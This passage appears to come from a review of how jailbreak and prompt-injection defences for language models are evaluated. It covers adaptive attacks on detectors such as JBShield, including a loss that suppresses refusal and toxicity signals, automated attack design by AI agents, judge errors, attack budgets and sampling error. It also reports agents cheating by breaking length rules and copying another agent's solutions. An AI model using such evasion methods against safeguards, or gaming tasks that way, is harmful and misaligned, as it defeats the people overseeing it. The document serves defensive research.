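*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) studies one defence in more detail and shows how much an attack's success depends on the choice of objective. JBShield measures two signals in a model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt. The "toxic" signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" signal separates disguised harmful requests from plain ones. JBShield blocks a prompt only if both signals are above their thresholds. Its creators had already tested it against an adapted version of GCG and reported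 a 0% success rate for the attack on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar also started from GCG, with full access to the model and the defence. But they replaced GCG's usual goal, an agreeable opening phrase, with goals based on the model's internal activity. One was to weaken the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. Their final attack minimised

$$L(s) = R(s) + T(s)^2$$

where *R* measures how strongly the suffix *s* leaves the model inclined to refuse, and *T* is JBShield's toxic signal. The slope of *T*² is 2*T*, so the second term pushes five times as hard when the signal is 0.5 as when it is 0.1. Once the signal is low, the search can concentrate on preventing a refusal.

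They tried each objective on 100 harmful requests. The search didn't always produce a suffix, and the paper's success rates include only the requests for which it did. The last column shows the number of successes out of all 100.

| What the attack tried to suppress | Suffixes found | Reported ASR | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Jailbreak signal only | 100 | 0% | 0 |
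| Both signals equally | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| Toxic signal only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic signal | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The attack that ignored the detector almost always failed, because JBShield caught nearly every suffix. Suppressing the jailbreak signal was easy and got past the detector, but the model then gave no harmful answers. Attacking both signals did poorly because lowering one tended to raise the other. A tester who had tried only this last attack would have been right to call it adaptive, and would have reported a success rate of 14%.

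Derya and Sunar conclude that an attack on JBShield has to suppress both the refusal signal and the toxic signal. Their results clearly support suppressing the toxic signal. The case for also suppressing the refusal signal is weaker, because the two best attacks each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests.

They then proposed their own defence, RTV, which checks the refusal pattern at three layers of the model and at the last five tokens of the prompt. It blocked every suffix that had beaten JBShield. The best attack they designed against RTV succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps.

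This self-test is more serious than most, but there are two reasons to doubt the 7%. First, the search stopped after 600 steps and the average run took 514, so many runs must have ended at or near the limit. More steps might not have helped much, though, because the successful runs were usually short. Second, RTV missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, an older attack that writes fluent text and that nobody had adapted to RTV. Some of those prompts may not have produced harmful answers, but an attacker would still do better to start from PAIR than from a suffix of odd tokens.

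### Telling a strong defence from a failed attack

Testers can do several things to find out whether a low success rate reflects a strong defence or a failed attack.

The simplest check is to run the same attack with the defence switched off. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested AgentDojo's fixed attack, it never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. Anyone using that attack to test a useless filter on GPT-5 Mini could therefore have reported an attack success rate of 0%. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended model, so it could have shown whether the filter made a difference.

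Testers can also check an attack one part at a time. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, divided an attack on an image classifier into four steps:

1. Run the defended classifier and confirm that it gives the right outputs.
2. Make the whole system differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Take a single step along the gradient and check that this makes some pictures fool the classifier.
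4. Extend the single step into a full attack such as PGD.

The third step is a low-effort way to check whether the gradient is useful. In one case, an AI agent attacking a defence couldn't differentiate part of it, so it wrote a substitute gradient that added up the pixel values. The program ran without errors and produced a nonzero gradient, but that gradient was unrelated to the classifier's decision. An attack that relied on it would have made the defence look strong.

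When an attack has more than one goal, recording its success at each goal separately helps show where it fails. In the tests of RTV, every prompt that got past the detector also produced a harmful answer, and the attack could prevent a refusal about 95% of the time. The detector was therefore the obstacle, and the search for a better attack should concentrate on getting past it.

A more demanding check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed such a test for image classifiers in 2022. The tester alters the defended classifier slightly so that every picture has an adversarial example within the permitted limit. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure against the original classifier is little evidence that the defence works. In the same year, Pintor and colleagues published measurements that reveal common faults in gradient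 attacks, such as vanished gradients.

Someone testing a filter for a language model could plant a similar weakness by making the filter ignore any message that contains a particular phrase. The phrase is hard to choose, because almost any search would find a very common word and almost none would find a random string of 20 characters. Passing the test also shows only that an attack can find weaknesses about as obvious as the planted one.

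Testers should also read the attacks that appear to succeed. When Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times. This scored highly because language models tend to echo repeated text, but it showed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such tricks.

### Attacks written by AI agents

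Designing an adaptive attack takes expertise, which is one reason authors often skip it. AI agents can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they do it on 75 image defences. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures, within the usual limit, so that the classifier gets them wrong. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

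Fifty-one of the defences use code that researchers released with their papers or that others wrote from those papers. The other 24 are exercises from a course on attacking defences, whose creators had rewritten the code to be easy to follow. In the final version of the study, Carlini and colleagues reported that a group of agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%.

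Much of the difficulty was in the programming. In an earlier round of tests, none of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The best agent in that round got 31 of the 51 real defences running properly, obtained a gradient for 22, made a single step work on 13 and completed the attack on 11. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so agents using current models would probably do better.

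*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the broader task of inventing better attack algorithms. The main agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, started with code and results for more than 30 existing methods, many of them descended from GCG. It wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, studied the result and tried again, usually about 100 times.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. Its best method then got 80% of 40 new requests past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75% with a very different algorithm.

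Other methods made the 70-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, whereas the best existing method succeeded 82% of the time even after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these methods without using MetaSecAlign, by trying to make smaller, unrelated models produce random strings of tokens.

*Claudini* argues that attacks found in this way should be the "minimum bar" for testing a defence, and calls them an automated form of adaptive attack. That description fits the attack on the safeguard model better than the attack on MetaSecAlign, which nobody had adapted to its target. The MetaSecAlign attack is closer to a stronger version of GCG that a tester could run unchanged on many models. It is arguably just as useful, but it wouldn't replace someone who looks for the flaw in a particular design.

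The agents created the new methods mostly by combining existing techniques and adjusting their settings. When the main agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Like GCG, all of the new methods need the target's weights.

The agents sometimes cheated too. After running out of real improvements, one made its suffixes longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. Another found a different agent running on the same computers, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. Test cases that the researchers had hidden from the agents showed that the first agent's tricks didn't improve the attack. Anyone who relies on an agent to test a defence needs similar precautions.

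An alternative is to train a model to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, which had some success against every model it trained against. It could also work through ten data-theft tasks in sequence and apply what it learned from one to the next. The paper acknowledges that people may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that the attacker misses.

### Are real attackers this capable?

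Defenders can object that these tests assume an unrealistic opponent. Few criminals read machine-learning papers, and a person who sends a malicious email usually can't read the reasoning of the recipient's AI agent. Contestants in the re-test could, and the automated search had access to the filters' confidence scores. Derya and Sunar's attack needed JBShield's thresholds and the model's weights. A company that keeps all of this private could reasonably expect outsiders to do worse.

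Nasr and colleagues answer with Kerckhoffs' principle. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of a particular attacker. They accept that a defence may rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, whereas many attackers can get a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

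The principle is especially hard to reject when the defence is published. Anyone can read the papers describing MELON and JBShield, and an attacker can download PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter and practise on them in private. Model Armor's design is proprietary, but the search still succeeded against it 90% of the time.

The attacks also needed less knowledge and effort than the objection implies. The search usually beat MELON without information about how it worked, and contestants won without knowing which defence they faced. In the AgentDojo tests, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Someone with an ordinary account could try that many, although failed searches used all 800 queries allowed.

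The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. An attacker who gets no response can't run the loop and has to prepare the attack on a copy of the system, which may behave differently from the real one. A developer who wants credit for this could report two results, one for an attacker who knows the design and sees the responses, and one for an attacker who doesn't. Keeping MELON's design secret would have lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B by 19 percentage points, but only until somebody worked out the design or leaked it.

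## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate also depends on who or what decides whether an attack worked. Code can check this for image classifiers and often for prompt injection, but a jailbreak produces text, and someone has to judge whether that text is harmful. A test may produce tens of thousands of answers, so researchers usually use an automated judge.

### Refusal phrases, classifiers and language models

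The judge that needs the least computation searches each answer for phrases that signal a refusal, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A classifier needs more computation. The one released with HarmBench, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to label answers as harmful or harmless. Many researchers now just give an ordinary chat model grading instructions.

Phrase matching counts any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a paper that had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The earlier paper had printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

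Their own judge, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal and to rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer that isn't a refusal and gets 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does any other answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

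To compare automated judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to score 1,361 answers from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were within 0.03 of the human average. Phrase matching also tended to put the jailbreak methods in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

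This is partly because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks in two experiments. In the first, they added the jailbreaks to forbidden requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers such requests even without a jailbreak. In the second, they added them to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

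### Judges that see harm where there is none

A judge that does well on one set of answers may do badly on another. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. They kept the answers that a version of StrongREJECT scored above 0.5, had people rate them from 1 to 5, and counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

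They collected 6,642 labels, 2,370 of their own and 4,272 from paid labellers. (The paper once gives the total as 6,442, which is a slip.) The paper counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, so people agreed with StrongREJECT on only 22% of the answers it had flagged. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages and reports 78% as harmful. If 78% of the answers had scored 3 or more, their number could not have fallen as the ratings rose from 1 to 5, as the paper says it did.

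Schwinn and colleagues blame three differences between the answers used to validate judges and the answers that attacks produce:

- **Attack shift.** Attacks can make a model write distorted or improbable text.
- **Model shift.** A judge validated on one model's answers may misread the style of another's.
- **Data shift.** Some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence.

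The effects combine unpredictably. When requests were sent without any disguise, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Half the answers in this test were harmful, so guessing would have scored 50%. A different threshold for calling an answer harmful wouldn't have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer from Llama higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

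The "coin flip" applies to a difficult set of answers. StrongREJECT had flagged all of them, so the set leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This may help explain why *RedDarwin* (2026) reports that a language-model judge agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 sampled answers. But the flagged answers determine the attack success rate, especially if the tester makes many attempts and counts a request as broken after a single flag.

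The random-scrambling attack Best-of-N used up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate of any attack. Its rate became the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful.

This correction is right if the tester keeps one flagged answer per request, but too harsh if there are more. Suppose a request has *K* flagged answers, each with an independent probability *p* of being harmful. The probability that at least one is harmful is

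$$1 - (1 - p)^{K}$$

With *p* at 22% and ten flagged answers, this is 92%. The true figure may be lower, because a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may make the same mistake on the others. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request for this reason.

Limbach and colleagues used the same formula when they checked their attack, IHO, against human labels. They report that judges can overstate ASR by up to 213%, a figure that comes from one older attack, Inpainting, on one defence, circuit breakers. The ASR there was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT, but 11.7% according to human labels for all 65 flagged answers. One of the researchers did all the labelling, without knowing which attack or defence had produced each answer.

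Models defended with circuit breakers often produce nonsense. Limbach and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 rated this nonsense as highly harmful, so a tester who used either as the judge could make the defence look much weaker than it is.

### Judges that miss harm

A judge that misses harmful answers makes a defence look better than it is. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 answers that three people had labelled. A majority of the labellers considered about 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge flags. The last column shows the share of all 596 answers that each judge flagged, calculated from its precision and recall.

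| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

A developer could therefore report an ASR of 3% or 53% for the same answers. The three chat models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better models or instructions would probably miss less. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because the answers came from its validation set. But *ATTCK-R* (2026) also found large differences among judges. On the same 279 conversations, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score of 86% (F1 combines precision and recall), compared with 66% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Qwen 3 8B.

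In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator found 494 successful attacks among 618 answers, whereas the automated grader found 402. The grader missed 31% of the successes the annotator found. It had been inconsistent or had abstained on most of the sampled answers, so it probably missed a smaller share of successes among ordinary answers.

A judge's verdict can also depend on an answer's style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only how answers were written, and the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. When Gao added harmless framing around harmful text that a judge had correctly flagged, the chat models' verdicts changed in 57% to 100% of cases, but the HarmBench classifier's changed in only 3%. A defence that teaches a model to begin with an apology could therefore lower the measured ASR even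 if the rest of the answer is just as harmful.

Adding more judges helps only to a limited degree, because judges often disagree and can be wrong even when they agree. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three language-model judges were unanimous on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found that judges were only moderately correlated, and warns against treating one judge's attack success rate as the truth. For several of the requests that Schwinn and colleagues studied, the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong.

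The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a judge based on fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Correcting a reported rate

If the tester makes one attempt per request, there is a simple formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let *α* be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge detects, which is the same as recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it miscounts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

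$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, half of the attacks on each of two systems really succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It nevertheless reports an average ASR of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply the following error rates:

| System | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
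| A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. A buyer who compared the two ASRs would choose A, although the systems are equally safe. Solving the formula for *α* removes the difference:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for B (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5.

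The correction is safe if people have labelled a large enough random sample of answers from the same system under the same attack, and if the TPR is well above the FPR. Using A's error rates to correct B's score would give (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack. The sample also has to include answers that the judge didn't flag, because otherwise nobody can tell how many successes it missed. This is why the labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't be used to estimate StrongREJECT's TPR.

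The formula divides by the gap between the TPR and the FPR, so a smaller gap makes *α* more sensitive to errors in the measured ASR. In the example the gap is 0.6, and an error of five percentage points in the ASR becomes an error of about eight points in *α*. The correction doesn't work when a judge is close to guessing. If a judge is right only 55% of the time on an evenly balanced set, the gap is 0.1 and the same error grows to 50 points.

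Multiplying the ASR by precision is simpler, but it doesn't correct for missed successes. On Gao's data it works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it lowers the 8% estimate only slightly.

Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. The judge in the example has a precision of 75% on system B when half the attacks succeed. Suppose a new defence cuts the true success rate to 5% and the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. The judge would report a success rate of 33%, and its precision would fall to 14%. A tester who corrected that rate with the old precision of 75% would get an ASR of 25%, five times the true rate.

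Repeated attempts are harder to judge because false alarms accumulate. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts that all fail. The tester has to allow for the judge's errors on individual answers before estimating how many requests the attack succeeded on.

### When the filter is also the judge

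A filter that blocks harmful answers does much the same job as a judge that counts them, and developers often use the same kinds of model for both. Eiras and colleagues list benchmarking, automated red-teaming and live filtering among the uses of safety judges.

If a defence uses a model to filter answers and the tester uses the same model to score them, the result is meaningless. Suppose Phi-3.5-mini had filtered the 596 answers in Gao's study. It would have blocked 216 and let through 380, of which about 95 were harmful. If it then scored those 380 with the same instructions and gave the same verdicts, it would label none of them harmful. The reported ASR would be 0%, although 16% of the 596 answers were harmful and had reached the user.

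Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues looked at how often a judge was right about answers that all their other judges had got wrong. One judge was right about only 17% of these, far below its overall accuracy.

When a judge guides the attack, as in IHO and *ATTCK-R*, the attack may learn to produce answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. The tester should therefore score the results with a judge that neither the defence nor the attack has used, and have people check a sample of the answers that the filter let through.

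Some tests avoid the problem by giving the attacker a goal that needs no interpretation. In Gandalf, an online game, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. They prove they have succeeded by typing in the password.

### The cost to legitimate users

Even a perfect judge would give the best possible score to a system that refuses everything. Beyer and colleagues say that current evaluations, among other faults, neglect the trade-off between safety and needless refusals.

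Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a way to measure both. They work at Lakera, the company that runs Gandalf, and used a version of the game to collect 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players, who faced randomly assigned setups and models. Their framework, D-SEC, treats attackers and legitimate users separately and counts whole sessions instead of single prompts. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers who never succeed. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of legitimate sessions in which the system blocks nothing. A developer can combine them as

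$$V = (1 - \lambda) \times \mathrm{AFR} + \lambda \times \mathrm{SCR}$$

where *λ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight legitimate users get.

Suppose a defence stops 80% of attackers and lets 95% of legitimate sessions finish. If *λ*, the weight on legitimate sessions, is 0.5, the defence scores 0.875 and a system that blocks everything scores 0.5. If *λ* is 0.1, the defence scores 0.815, which is lower than the 0.9 for the system that blocks everything. The combined score can help a developer who has already decided how to weigh the two rates, but a published evaluation should give both so that readers can apply their own weights.

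Counting sessions also shows how small error rates add up. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary prompts at random will interrupt about 18% of 20-prompt sessions.

One of the Gandalf experiments shows the trade-off. Pfister and colleagues simulated a rule that ends a session after three flagged messages, and tested it on attacks that had got past all their defences. With the strongest defence, the rule stopped 75% of these attacks but also cut off some legitimate users.

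The number of false refusals depends heavily on which legitimate requests the tester chooses. Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary chat prompts and 60 borderline ones, which were legitimate requests they wrote to resemble attacks. Most defences had very different completion rates on the two sets. An IT support service would probably receive more borderline messages than a general chatbot, so its operator might learn very little from a low false refusal rate on everyday chat.

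A defence can also change answers without blocking them. In the Gandalf tests, adding strict security instructions to the prompt made the chatbot's answers shorter and changed their content, even for harmless requests. A shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, but the completion rate doesn't measure the change. For an AI agent, a tester can measure the loss of usefulness more directly by counting completed tasks, as Nasr and colleagues did in their re-test.

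Measuring false refusals can also require a judge. When a defence is part of the model, its refusals are ordinary text, and Pfister and colleagues used a classifier to recognise them. A tester should check that classifier against human labels too, because if it misses polite or indirect refusals, the defence will seem to refuse fewer legitimate requests than it does.

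## Setting the attacker's budget and comparing defences

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had. A defence that stops nearly every first attempt may fail most of the time against someone who tries a hundred times. The ranking of two defences can also reverse as the number of attempts grows.

### How attempts add up

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

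$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

If *p* is 1%, ten tries give a 9.6% chance of success and 69 tries give an even chance.

In practice, some goals are easier to achieve than others. If goal *g* has its own probability *p_g*, the expected ASR over *n* goals is the average

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_g)^{k}\right]$$

In an imaginary comparison, defence A fails 2% of the time on every goal, while defence B fails half the time on 10% of the goals and never on the rest.

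| Tries per goal | ASR against A | ASR against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

Defence A looks better than the other up to the attacker's fifth try, but much worse by the hundredth. Two papers would therefore correctly rank the defences in opposite orders if one allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

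The right budget depends on the attacker. Someone who hides an injection in a popular web page may get only one try at each AI agent that reads it, but can reach thousands of agents. The one-try rate then gives the expected share of agents compromised, and A is the better defence. Someone who wants a particular company's data will keep trying, which favours B. B's weak spots are also easier for its developer to find, because a few tries at each goal expose nearly all of them.

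### The figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's testing, includes a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt at every goal had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, so some goals must be easier to achieve than others, or attempts at the same goal must tend to fail together because the attacks are similar.

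The three figures don't show what the ASR would be with a larger budget. They fit a model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of goals and no chance on the rest, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%. They fit about equally well if the chance is 8.3% on 56% of goals and 0.18% on the other 44%, which gives 4.7%, 33% and 63%. After 1,000 attempts, the ASR would still be 63% in the first case but 93% in the second.

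Opus 4.5 faced a fixed set of these attacks, which did not adapt to it. Gray Swan took them from a competition among expert red-teamers and kept those that worked on several models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* wrongly attributes the figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. Anthropic reported the Shade results separately. When Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent with extended thinking (longer reasoning before it acts), Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

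Anthropic can't extend the original series to newer models because it has retired the benchmark. Its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases, according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The replacement benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 fixed attacks. Against Opus 5, these attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection tests.

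The table compares some of these results with what the formula predicts if every attempt has the same chance of success. The last row is for an OpenAI model on the replacement benchmark.

| Model and test | ASR per attempt | Attempts per goal | Measured ASR | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original fixed attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, Shade, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
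| Opus 5, Shade, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, newer fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured rate is well below the prediction in every row, even for Shade, which can learn from its failures. A tester therefore can't calculate the ASR for a large budget from the ASR for one attempt and has to run the attempts.

Results from different system cards can mislead because the attacker changes between tests. Gray Swan keeps improving Shade, and Anthropic's July test used an attacker already optimised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. This may be why Opus 5 appears more vulnerable than Opus 4.5 in the table's coding test. When the models used extended thinking, the July attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios against Opus 5 and 23 against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

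Reversals like the one between A and B also occur in real tests. Anthropic's safeguards include probes, which inspect what an agent's tools return and flag likely injections. In the coding test, adding probes to Claude Mythos 5 reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The probes would appear to help or hurt depending on which of the two measures a developer published, though differences this small could be due to chance.

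Readers also need to know what an ASR is a percentage of. On a page about its browser defences, Anthropic reports an ASR of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an attacker who had 100 attempts per environment. This is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded, so the share of environments with at least one successful attack could be anything from a few per cent to 100%.

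### One answer against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Similarly, doctors wouldn't compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, however many patients they had. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its intended quantity accurately. A judge's errors can make the rate inaccurate.

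Their main example of a failure of coherence is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-based search for suffixes. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. They tried 49 settings and collected eight answers at each, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model chose the most promising answer, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and then collected one answer.

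A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search succeeded.

They also re-examined the claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable. They tested two Llama 2 models on 100 of the original requests, collecting 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. Over 49 tries, a small chance can become a likely success.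 Extra randomness therefore made the models less like imaginary defence B and more like A.

Another study had compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per request. Its baseline, the original request with no jailbreak, got only one try and succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each original request 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers a lot, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Many of the requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger. But it shows that repetition alone could account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success.

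Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who presents a new jailbreak that uses many tries should show that it beats plain repetition. They suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline, since it also makes a random change to the request each time. Best-of-N's results depend heavily on *N*, the number of tries. A request that succeeds on average once in 2,000 tries has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries, but only about a 5% chance in 100. An ASR for Best-of-N should therefore be reported with the value of *N*.

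### Attacks that take several rounds

An attacker's budget can also be measured in rounds, where the attacker reads each response before writing the next attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the defender treats every message as a new conversation. With the same scenarios, models and scoring, attack success rates were 0–1% when only the first round counted and 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had up to 15 rounds.

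The increase doesn't show how much the attackers learned from the responses. If each round independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14% of the time. To separate learning from repetition, a tester could run the same attacker for 15 rounds without showing it the responses.

The choice of attacker matters too. Pooling the attacks from three leading models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model found. Three attackers make three times as many attempts, though, so the larger budget may explain part of this gain. A claim about "15 rounds" should therefore include how many attackers had 15 rounds each.

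### Sampling error

Test results also vary by chance. Suppose an attack fails in all 40 cases of a test. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.2%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 7%. For larger tests, the upper limit after no successes in *n* cases is roughly 3/*n*:

| Cases, all failures | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
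|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 420 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A tester who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs at least 299 cases without a single success.

The test of RETA, the defence that trains an agent to check its actions against the user's task, is an example of this. On one of the two models in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the six adaptive attacks succeeded only seven times in total. One attack accounted for three of those successes, which leaves four for the other five attacks, so at least one attack must have failed in all 40 cases. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Even that limit assumes that the 40 cases are a random sample, but they came from a subset chosen for its vulnerability, so they may be a poor guide to the success rate on ordinary cases.

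Making more attempts per scenario doesn't make up for testing few scenarios. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and succeeded in one scenario. If the 14 scenarios are a random sample of possible ones, the 95% confidence interval for the share that Shade could break still runs from about 1% to 31%, even after 2,800 attempts.

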